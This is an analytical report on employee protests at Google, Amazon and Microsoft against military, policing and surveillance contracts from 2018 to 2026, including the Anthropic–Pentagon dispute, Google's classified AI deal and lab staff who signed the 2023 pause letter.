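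It is harder still to show that the principles restrained Maven. The *Washington Post* reported in 2025 that officials in the Pentagon's AI office under President Biden had held back some AI development over concerns about safety and reliability, but that this caution had since ended. Even if the principles contributed to it, it did not last under the next administration. The Pentagon interprets its own rules, as Google did. The principles require AI to be traceable, so investigators should be able to establish which data led Maven to recommend the school in Minab, but the principles do not require the Pentagon to publish the findings.

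## Later protests at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and how employers responded

Employees at Google, Amazon and Microsoft tried several times between 2018 and 2025 to repeat the result of the Maven protests. The table covers the six best-known campaigns. Google eventually dropped one disputed project, and Microsoft ended part of another. Amazon suspended sales of a disputed product to the police, but it did so two years after its employees had asked, and mostly for other reasons.

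| Campaign | Demand | Tactic | Numbers | Employer's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and immigration enforcement, 2018 | Cancel the contract | Open letter | Over 100 signers | Said the contract covered office software | Contract continued |
| Amazon and the police, 2018 | Stop selling facial recognition to police | Letter to Jeff Bezos | About 450 signers | Kept selling | Sales to police suspended in June 2020 |
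| Google's Dragonfly, 2018–19 | Openness, then cancellation | Letters, resignations, a challenge by privacy staff | 1,400 signers | Withdrew key data, moved engineers | Terminated by July 2019 |
| Microsoft's Army headsets, 2019 | Cancel the contract | Open letter | Over 100 signers | Refused publicly | Contract grew |
| Project Nimbus, from 2021 | End the contract | Letters, rallies, sit-ins | Over 250 signers at Google in May 2021 | Google dismissed about 50 people in 2024 | Contract continues |
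| Microsoft and the Israeli military, to 2025 | Cut all ties | Disruptions, encampment, sit-in | About a dozen staff dismissed or arrested | Dismissals and two reviews | One unit lost some services |

### Soldiers, police and immigration officers

In June 2018, while the American government was separating migrant children from their parents, Microsoft employees asked their chief executive, Satya Nadella, to cancel a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Nadella condemned the separations, but Microsoft kept the contract, which he said covered email, calendars and document storage.

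The same month, Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, to stop selling the company's facial recognition software to the police and to stop hosting Palantir, which worked for ICE. Amazon did neither at the time, but it suspended police use of the software in June 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd and two days after IBM announced that it was leaving the facial recognition business. Pressure from this much larger movement outside the company, more than the employees' earlier request, probably led to the suspension.

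Microsoft's headset contract resembled Maven more closely because the customer was the military and the product was meant for combat. The US Army had agreed to pay up to $479 million for a version of HoloLens, a headset that overlays information on what the wearer sees. In February 2019 employees wrote that they had not signed up to develop weapons. Nadella replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. In 2021 the Army awarded the company a production deal worth up to $21.9 billion.

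Microsoft also had a way to accommodate individual objectors with little disruption to its business. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in October 2018 that employees who were uncomfortable with a military project could ask to move to other work. A transfer lets the employee avoid work they object to, and the company can replace them with someone willing.

### Dragonfly and the privacy team

Dragonfly was Google's prototype search engine for China, which would have blocked results on subjects such as democracy and human rights. The public learned of it in August 2018, two months after Google decided not to renew Maven. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness about the project and more say in what they built. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned over Dragonfly. In late November hundreds of employees publicly called on Google to cancel it. Liz Fong-Jones,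 the engineer who had fought the real-names rule, proposed a strike if Google launched Dragonfly without a proper privacy and security review, and her colleagues put more than $200,000 into a strike fund.

A much smaller group did the most direct damage to Dragonfly, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018). Dragonfly's engineers needed to know what people in China searched for, so they collected queries from 265.com, a Google-owned Chinese web directory whose search box sent visitors to Baidu, the country's leading search engine. They looked at the sites Google would have returned for those queries, tested which ones China's censorship system blocked, and built a list of thousands for Dragonfly to hide.

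Google's procedures called for its privacy staff to review such use of search data, but nobody had told them about it. They found out from The Intercept's reporting in August and confronted the executives in charge. After several discussions, Google told the engineers to stop using the data. The engineers had to work instead with queries from Chinese speakers in countries such as the United States and Malaysia, but these queries were too different from the original data to produce accurate results. Google then moved several groups of engineers to other projects.

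Unlike the people who signed letters, the privacy team had authority under company procedure over something the project needed. That authority came close to a formal veto, but the team could use it only because somebody had leaked the project and a reporter had published the details.

Outside pressure was also growing. Vice President Mike Pence had called for an end to Dragonfly in October. Congress questioned Pichai on 11 December, according to the Intercept reporter's list of stories in Gallagher (2018), *Google China Censored Search Coverage*, six days before The Intercept reported that work had effectively ended. Two of the outlet's sources said that the leaks and the backlash inside and outside Google had forced executives to shelve the plan, at least for a time. The sources were anonymous and were speaking to the outlet that had exposed the project, but later events mostly fit their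 account. "Effectively ended" was premature, since employees found about 100 people still assigned to Dragonfly in March 2019. Google told the Senate that July that it had terminated the project.

Dragonfly was also easy to stop because Google had no customer or contract for it, although stopping meant giving up a potentially huge market.

### Project Nimbus and a contract built to withstand protest

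Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. Israel's finance ministry announced the winners in April 2021. The next month, an 11-day conflict killed more than 250 people, most of them in Gaza. The same month, more than 250 Google employees asked the company to end contracts with institutions that they said supported violations of Palestinian rights.

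Israel had prepared for the possibility that the companies would stop providing services. Data Center Dynamics, citing the *Times of Israel*, reported that a journalist asked Zviel Ganz, a finance ministry lawyer, whether the companies could shut down their services. "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no," he said. He added that they could not deny service to particular government bodies either, so Google could not serve schools and hospitals while refusing to serve the army.

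Google understood these terms before it signed. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal assessment from about three months before the award. According to the assessment, Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the services and could not restrict what the defence ministry moved onto them. Israel could use them for anything that did not break the law applying to the customer. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired, recommended withholding machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. By 2022 Google was offering its full range of AI tools to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry. Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, according to a later internal report, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

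Google says publicly that its terms of service govern Nimbus, and that the contract is not meant for secret work or for military work connected with weapons or spying. Contract documents that The Intercept (2024) reviewed contradict the first claim, because they refer to an "adjusted" policy that Google and Israel drafted together. An Israeli finance ministry spokesperson later confirmed that the amended terms were confidential. The documents are better evidence than the public statement, but outsiders can't tell how much the adjusted policy permits without the full text.

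The protest grew slowly. In October 2021 employees of Google and Amazon published an anonymous letter against the contract. With support from the activist groups Jewish Voice for Peace and MPower Change, the letter grew into No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign to end the contract. By April 2024 more than 200 Google workers had joined the campaign, whereas nearly 5,000 had signed the Maven letter. Joining a campaign takes more commitment than signing a letter, so the gap in support may be smaller than it looks.

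Boaz Maoz, the head of Google Cloud in Israel, said in July 2021 that the company respected its employees' views, but that "the opinions of the employees don't affect the way we run our business". *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done* (Orbach, 2021) also quotes him as saying that hundreds of employees had helped with the bid over two years. Those employees therefore knew of the project when objecting might still have worked, but the known protests began only after Google had won the contract.

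In 2022 Google told Ariel Koren, a marketing manager and prominent critic of Nimbus, to move to São Paulo within 17 days or lose her job. She called this retaliation and later resigned. The US National Labor Relations Board dismissed her case for lack of evidence. In March 2024 Google fired a cloud engineer who had shouted at a company event that he refused to build technology that "empowers genocide". On 16 April dozens of employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Nine faced trespassing charges. Google fired 28 people at first and about 50 in all. The campaign said that some of those fired had not taken part, which Google denied.

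The campaigners then tried to put pressure on recruitment, as the Maven letter had. In June 2024, more than 1,100 students and young workers pledged not to take jobs at Google or Amazon while the Nimbus contract continued, but neither company withdrew from it.

The contract's terms only partly explain this failure. Google could in principle break the agreement and pay for doing so, since its own report described its freedom to leave as limited rather than absent. But it had much more to lose than it did over Maven. The internal assessment estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and private companies. At the 20 per cent profit margin assumed in the earlier Maven example, that would be a profit of $660 million, compared with $34 million for the cost of the protest. Breaking such a contract would also worry a company's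 other government customers. And the contract had no renewal date at which management could quietly give way, as Greene did when she let the Maven contract expire.

### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

Microsoft had lost the Nimbus competition and sold to Israel's defence ministry on ordinary commercial terms, which prohibited using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Current and former employees campaigned for it to cut all ties with the Israeli military. In May 2025 the company said that an internal and an external review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza.

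On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit that intercepts communications, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to the summary of the allegations in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), the system captured millions of calls a day, and intelligence sources said that officers used them to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. On 15 August, in an update to its earlier statement, Microsoft (2025) announced a second review, this time by the law firm Covington & Burling.

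On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including on data storage in the Netherlands. He did not mention the protests but thanked the newspaper, writing that its sources had information Microsoft could not get because it did not look at its customers' content.

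The order of events supports Smith's emphasis on the press. The campaign had been running for more than a year when the first reviews found nothing, while the second review began within days of the article. The best-known protests came after the second review had begun. Around 20 August, employees, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle. The following week, seven people got into Smith's office and broadcast their sit-in live. Only two still worked for Microsoft, according to Ferra.ru's *Microsoft уволила двух сотрудников за «захват» офиса президента компании* (2025), a Russian summary of a report by The Verge. Microsoft dismissed both. According to a photo caption in The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025), a dozen employees were dismissed or arrested after protests.

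Employees still had some influence. Smith addressed his announcement to them, acknowledged that many of them cared about the subject, and had already discussed it at a staff meeting. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, lists employees, shareholders and the public among those who had raised concerns. A text for investors on Microsoft's own website is highly critical of the company and credits "persistent media reporting and employee and public outcry".

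Insiders may also have helped by leaking. The *Guardian*'s reporting cited leaked Microsoft documents, and Smith wrote that the newspaper had relied "in part" on sources outside the company. Nobody has publicly established who supplied the documents. If employees did, a few people with access to documents achieved more than the whole visible campaign. Microsoft would probably not have acted in September 2025 without the article, but it might well have acted even if there had been no protests, perhaps more slowly.

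The cut-off was narrow, and Microsoft went on supplying the ministry with software, cloud computing and AI services such as translation. The unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon, and by May 2026 the ministry's technology units had shifted much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, the two companies bound by Nimbus. Microsoft's decision therefore disrupted the surveillance, but there is little reason to think the surveillance ended. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that the organisers were still making their original demand in August 2026.

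Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Alon Haimovich, who ran Microsoft's Israeli sales office, left after headquarters investigated the office's dealings with the defence ministry. Microsoft promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts. A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice organisation in Seattle, objected that the press, not Microsoft's own checks, had found the misuse. Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers examined the stored data, so better checks before signing would not necessarily catch future misuse.

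### How employers made protest harder

In the years after the Maven protest, Google dismantled much of the internal openness that had helped employees to organise it.

Google began by restricting discussion among employees. In 2019 it issued guidelines discouraging political argument at work. That November, citing leaks, it made its weekly all-hands meetings less frequent and limited them to products and business strategy. Laura Nolan later recalled that it also closed many mailing lists. Employees now had fewer ways to tell thousands of colleagues about a troubling contract, and fewer chances to make an executive answer questions about it at a company-wide meeting.

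Google also revised its policy to limit employees' access to documents outside their own jobs. Activists called the policy vague and said that reading other teams' documents had always been normal at Google, which had promoted its openness when recruiting. They also objected to a calendar tool that tracked events with more than 100 participants. Secrecy had already been tighter on Dragonfly, whose managers withheld information from the privacy team. It was tighter still on Nimbus, which included a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who were to receive information from Israel that they could not share with the rest of Google.

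Google then used its access rules as grounds for dismissing employees. In November 2019 it suspended Rebecca Rivers, who had protested against its work for the US border agency, and Laurence Berland, who had protested against YouTube's handling of hate speech. About 200 people demonstrated in support of them in San Francisco. Days later Google dismissed both, along with Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman, for obtaining and distributing business information outside the scope of their jobs. Rivers said investigators had mostly asked about her activism. In December the company dismissed Kathryn Spiers, who had made a workplace tool display a reminder of employees' legal rights. Google said she had misused a security tool, but she said she had the necessary approvals.

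Before this, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, two organisers of the 2018 walkout, had said Google was demoting or reassigning them in retaliation. Google denied it, and both left in mid-2019. The company also hired IRI Consultants, a firm known for fighting unions, and between 2018 and 2020 ran an internal campaign called Project Vivian to dissuade employees from joining unions.

The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, took the dismissals to the labour board. In December 2020 the board issued a formal complaint accusing Google of interfering with legally protected organising. Google settled privately with Berland in July 2021, and the board never ruled on whether the dismissals were lawful. The case brought documents about Project Vivian to light. But the dismissals removed the organisers at once, while the board took a year to issue its complaint, and the private settlement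 set no precedent for later organisers to rely on.

Microsoft used some of the same methods. In May 2025 employees found that its mail system was blocking messages containing words such as "Palestine" and "Gaza", and Microsoft said it was trying to reduce mass political emails. After the Unit 8200 affair it gave staff a new channel for reporting concerns about the use of its technology, anonymously if they wished. The channel is useful to an employee who knows of a breach and fears for their job, but reports go to the company and not to colleagues, so it does not help employees find others who agree with them.

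A company that cannot easily leave a contract has less need for the other methods, because management can tell protesters that it does not control the decision. Israel wrote the restrictive terms of the Nimbus contract, and Google accepted them to win the business. There is no evidence that Google wanted the terms as protection against its own staff, though Maoz used the contract that way when asked about the petition.

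### What the successful campaigns had in common

Google stopped Dragonfly and let its Maven contract lapse, and Microsoft cut off some of its services to Israel's Unit 8200. None of these decisions required the company to break a commitment, because the Maven contract was expiring, Dragonfly had not launched, and Unit 8200 appeared to have violated Microsoft's terms. Google could not withdraw from Nimbus as easily.

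However, protests did not succeed just because a company could easily leave a contract. Microsoft could have declined to bid for the Army's larger headset contract in 2021 and let its ICE contract expire, but it had defended both deals openly, so there was little to expose. In the three more successful campaigns, leaks and press reports showed that a company had misled its staff, bypassed its own procedures or failed to enforce its own rules. Exposure alone was not enough either, since Google kept the Nimbus contract after reporters published damaging documents about it.

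The size and militancy of the campaigns explain less about their outcomes. The Microsoft campaign was far smaller and more disruptive than the one over Maven, and it won part of what it wanted. The Nimbus campaign was also small and disruptive but won nothing. Dismissals don't explain the difference either, because Microsoft dismissed protesters shortly before making its concession.

This comparison covers seven campaigns at three companies, including Maven. Only three of the campaigns won even part of what they asked for from their employer while they were under way. With so few cases, several other explanations fit about as well. For instance, politicians in both American parties attacked Dragonfly, while Nimbus served a close American ally. The cases also influenced one another, since Google tightened its rules after losing over Maven, and Israel wrote its tender with boycotts in mind.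 All seven campaigns reached the newspapers, but if a few engineers persuaded a manager to drop a project quietly, neither side had much reason to publicise it.

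## Why a similar protest failed over classified AI in 2026

In late April 2026, about 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to keep the company's AI off the Pentagon's classified networks. Google signed a deal to supply it anyway, and no later protest has changed that. The employer, customer and main tactic were the same as in the Maven dispute, so this is the closest test so far of whether employees could repeat the 2018 result. The 2026 dispute began at Anthropic, where management itself refused what the Pentagon wanted.

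### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

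In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with an **any-lawful-use clause**, a contract term that lets the government use an AI model for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic defended the two limits on different grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Beatrice Nolan writes that agencies can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers, and that AI can combine it into a detailed picture of somebody's life. Such surveillance could legally cover much of the population.

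The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Jack Shanahan, the general who had directed Maven, was more sympathetic to Anthropic. He wrote that week that nobody should consider any current language model for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

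### The "supply chain risk" label

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government business, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

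Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label about an hour later and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Congress had created the label for a different problem, since the law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system or maliciously give it an unwanted function. In a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon justified the label by claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a war. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, the memo's author,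 Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

Because Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the label in March, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

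The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

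On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can go on excluding Claude from its supply chain.

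### Support from rival companies' employees

Employees at other companies organised before the deadline passed. Labour unions and activist groups at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, including No Tech for Apartheid, urged their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands too and to disclose their contracts with immigration agencies. A separate letter asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "stand together" and refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. About 800 people at Google and 100 at OpenAI signed it, according to The Next Web.

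The Maven petition had asked one company to give up one contract, which left the Pentagon free to hire another company. The joint letter was meant to make that harder, since the Pentagon could not have replaced Anthropic so easily if its main rivals had refused the same terms. But this could work only if every major supplier refused. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to similar terms.

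Employees of OpenAI and Google then backed Anthropic in the Washington case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders try to inform a court's decision, on 13 March. Although they worked for Anthropic's competitors, the signers argued that its concerns were legitimate. The most prominent signer was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models.

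The brief did affect the Pentagon. *Why I left Google DeepMind* reproduces a *New York Times* passage quoting a former official, who said that the Google signatures had added to doubts about the company. Some in the administration feared that Google would agree to broad military use and then back out, as it had over Maven. Google still signed a deal about six weeks after the employees filed their brief.

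### What the backlash at OpenAI achieved

OpenAI said that its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Many people did not believe the company, partly because it had earlier endorsed Anthropic's limits and then taken the business Anthropic lost. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior staff member resigned. Sam Altman apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

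Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that by May the contract appeared to contain a real guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of the text and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

This counts as a small gain for employees, though they share the credit with ChatGPT's customers. The letter that 100 of them signed had asked OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demand, but OpenAI accepted the demand with better wording. It is hard to say how much the staff contributed, since the dissent, the boycott and the resignation came close together. A comparison with Google suggests that customers mattered a great deal. Google's employees also protested, with more signatures and some senior signatories, but there was no comparable boycott, and Google made no known change to its contract.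 With only two companies to compare, this is only a reasonable guess.

### The April letter and the terms Google signed

Google was already a large supplier of AI to the Pentagon. Its Gemini chatbot had powered GenAI.mil, a platform open to all defence personnel, since December 2025. In March 2026 Google added AI agents for unclassified tasks such as summarising meetings and building budgets. That month Michael said the Pentagon would begin with unclassified work, then move to classified and top-secret work.

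**Classified work** is government work on secret networks, where the supplier's staff usually cannot see how their product is used. The letter to Pichai was mainly about this problem. Its signers wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They argued that Google could prevent harmful uses only by refusing all classified work, because otherwise it would not know about them or be able to stop them. More than 20 signers were directors or vice presidents, and a third of all signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

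The organisers sent the letter on Monday 27 April. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who later resigned, writes that the first reports of a signed deal appeared the same day. He learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 that night, and says Google never announced it internally. A week later the letter had about 1,000 signatures, but a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues still had not heard of the contract.

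The contract allows any lawful purpose. One clause describes mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, as purposes for which Google's technology is "not intended" and "should not be used". Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Google also accepted that it has no veto over how the government uses its models.

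Google must also adjust its safety filters, the software that blocks certain requests or answers, when the government asks. Bullock reads this to mean that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the Pentagon from doing something lawful. This may be the most important concession in the contract, because a filter can keep working on a network that Google cannot see, while a promise about use depends on the customer keeping it. Bullock found no similar duty in the published part of OpenAI's contract, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

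Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the American military and would continue to do so. As Nolan notes, Google could also point out that most of its competitors had agreed to similar terms and that refusing might expose it to legal and commercial risks.

Managers also reassured employees that the Pentagon was getting only "API access". This normally means that a customer's software sends requests to a model on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can check them. Turner considers the phrase misleading because the military would be unlikely to send secret plans to Google. He guesses that Google instead installs servers inside a government network with no connection back to the company. He has not seen the installation, but the April letter also assumed that the networks would be air-gapped in this way.

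### What Turner tried inside Google

Turner's essay is the most detailed account of the opposition within Google. He is not neutral, and he tells readers that they cannot verify his characterisations and should weigh them accordingly. But the court brief is public, and the *New York Times* reported on one of his petitions.

Turner began in January with a campaign against Google's sales to immigration agencies, and turned to the Pentagon deal in February. He thought Google had learned to withstand petitions and sit-ins, and would not much care if 100 research engineers quit. He thought it might care about losing ten people who were hard to replace, or even one, so he chose Dean. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner hoped Dean would tell Pichai he could not stay if Google signed the deal. He preferred to rely on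 one person because Pichai could break up a larger group by offering some members retention bonuses.

About 250 employees signed a petition that Turner wrote to show Dean he had support. Turner also took holiday to write 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules, so that Dean would have something specific to demand. The proposal prohibited autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body would advise Dean and Pichai on contracts and could delay a deal by no more than ten days. If executives overruled it, they would have to disclose this in a yearly report to the company's AI staff.

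The two men had lunch on 17 March. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he head the review body, and Turner does not disclose what else they discussed. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. Google signed the deal before anyone had given him an assessment. Throughout March, senior managers had assured him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept an any-lawful-use deal.

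At a conference in Paris in February, Turner also asked Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, to get the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to support Anthropic. By Turner's account, Russell agreed and, from the stage, called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket". The association's interim director promised to poll its members, but the poll never took place and the association made no statement. In 2018, by contrast, academics had publicly backed Google's employees.

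Turner concludes that Dean probably never threatened to leave, because the contract contains no binding limits. That inference is weak, since Pichai could have signed despite such a threat. But nobody is known to have made one, so the 2026 dispute does not settle whether a few people whom Google could not easily replace might have stopped the deal by threatening to leave.

### The people who left

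Turner resigned in June without first taking another job. He knew of only one other person who had left over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security. Mayrhofer said management had "lost its moral compass". His notice period ran from June to August.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, held out longer. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids, and she signed the April letter. The day after news of the contract, she stopped working and used sick leave and holiday to stay away. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) calls this a personal "sick-out". She resigned in October, citing Google's contracts with Israel as well as the Pentagon. In a letter to colleagues, she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive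 impact on society".

Dean left in August to found a start-up with several other researchers. Turner credits him with keeping his pledge but acknowledges that no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon. Other explanations are at least as likely. On the day the news broke, Hassabis gave up his title as DeepMind's chief executive. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the laboratory's troubles to those three problems.

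Three people are known to have resigned over the contract, compared with about a dozen over Maven. The Maven employees left while Google was still deciding whether to renew that contract. Turner, Mayrhofer and Liguori left over a period of months after Google had signed, when they could punish Google for the decision but no longer prevent it.

### Which differences mattered

| | Maven, 2018 | Classified AI, 2026 |
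|---|---|---|
| Rival suppliers | Amazon and Microsoft were willing, and later took Maven work | OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the terms |
| Government retaliation | Officials criticised Google | The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing |
| Secrecy | Unclassified data; employees learned what the project did | Google cannot see what the military does with Gemini |
| Signatories | Over 3,100 within about five weeks, nearly 5,000 in all | About 600 when Google signed, about 1,000 a week later |
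| Place in the business | One small contract in the cloud division | Gemini, Google's main AI product |

The smaller number of signatures probably explains little of the failure. Size did not determine whether the earlier campaigns at Google, Amazon and Microsoft succeeded, and the 2026 letter had more support from senior managers than one would expect from its total. The total was lower partly because Google had restricted internal discussion and layoffs had made employees more cautious.

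Rival suppliers do not fully explain the outcome either, because Google had willing competitors in 2018 and still gave up Maven. The difference was that the contract looked worse in 2018, when Google had secretly joined a drone programme, than in 2026, when it was following OpenAI, which had already taken most of the public anger. The DeepMind researcher suspected Google was hoping people had moved on.

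The threat of retaliation was new and serious. Anthropic said the label had cost it billions of dollars in business, and any executive at Google could see that refusing might bring the same treatment. By the time Google signed, Lin had temporarily blocked one designation, but the Washington court had declined on 8 April to suspend the other.

Still, Google was moving towards the deal before the Pentagon punished anyone. It had dropped its pledge on weapons a year earlier. On 26 February, the day before the blacklisting, Turner cited press reports that Google had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work and was close to a classified deal. Retaliation also cannot explain why Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's, since both companies negotiated with the same Pentagon. Retaliation better explains why Google would find it hard to back out now.

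Secrecy did more to weaken the protest. Google's employees objected before the company signed, which should have given them an advantage over the Maven protesters, but they had little to expose. The Maven protest had drawn on leaks about the work and its value. On a classified network, employees may never learn that Gemini helped to choose a target, so they cannot leak it or confront an executive about it at a meeting.

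The protest failed mainly because of Gemini's place in Google's business and the company's renewed interest in defence work. Google could drop Maven without affecting anything else it sold, but by 2026 the Pentagon wanted Gemini, which Google was developing for everyone. The value of Google's contract is not public, but Anthropic's agreement of July 2025 was worth up to $200 million over two years. At the 20 per cent margin assumed earlier for Maven, a contract of that size would bring $40 million in profit, more than the $34 million that the protest cost in that example, even without any later business.

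Employees working on a general-purpose product also have fewer specifically military tasks to refuse. The engineers who declined to build the air gap in 2018 could refuse that one task and carry on with the rest of their jobs. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that improvements he had worked on for other reasons might now help to harm people. Researchers like him cannot refuse only the military part of their work, because improving Gemini for the public also improves it for the Pentagon.

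## Lab employees and the calls to slow AI, from the 2023 pause letter to 2026

Employees who worry about general-purpose AI itself have no single contract or task to refuse, because the technology is their company's main business. Since 2023 they have mostly expressed this worry by signing public letters, and the number who signed has depended heavily on what each letter asked for.

### Who signed the pause letter

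The best known of these letters is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Signers of this **pause letter** called on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. They wanted labs and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

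The 2023 pause letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Very few came from the **frontier labs**, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Within weeks, members of an online forum had counted seven research scientists and engineers from DeepMind, none from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They did not count signers from the rest of Google.

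One reader knew that several people at OpenAI worried about AI's risks and found it odd that exactly one had signed. The reader found no profile for the supposed researcher on LinkedIn or Google Scholar and guessed that no OpenAI researcher had really signed. The forum's figure for OpenAI became "probably" none. The DeepMind figure is better supported. In a news item, Falseto (2023) names three of the signers, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, but may have taken the names from the same list. Krakovna had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so her signature is weak evidence that the letter persuaded people at DeepMind.

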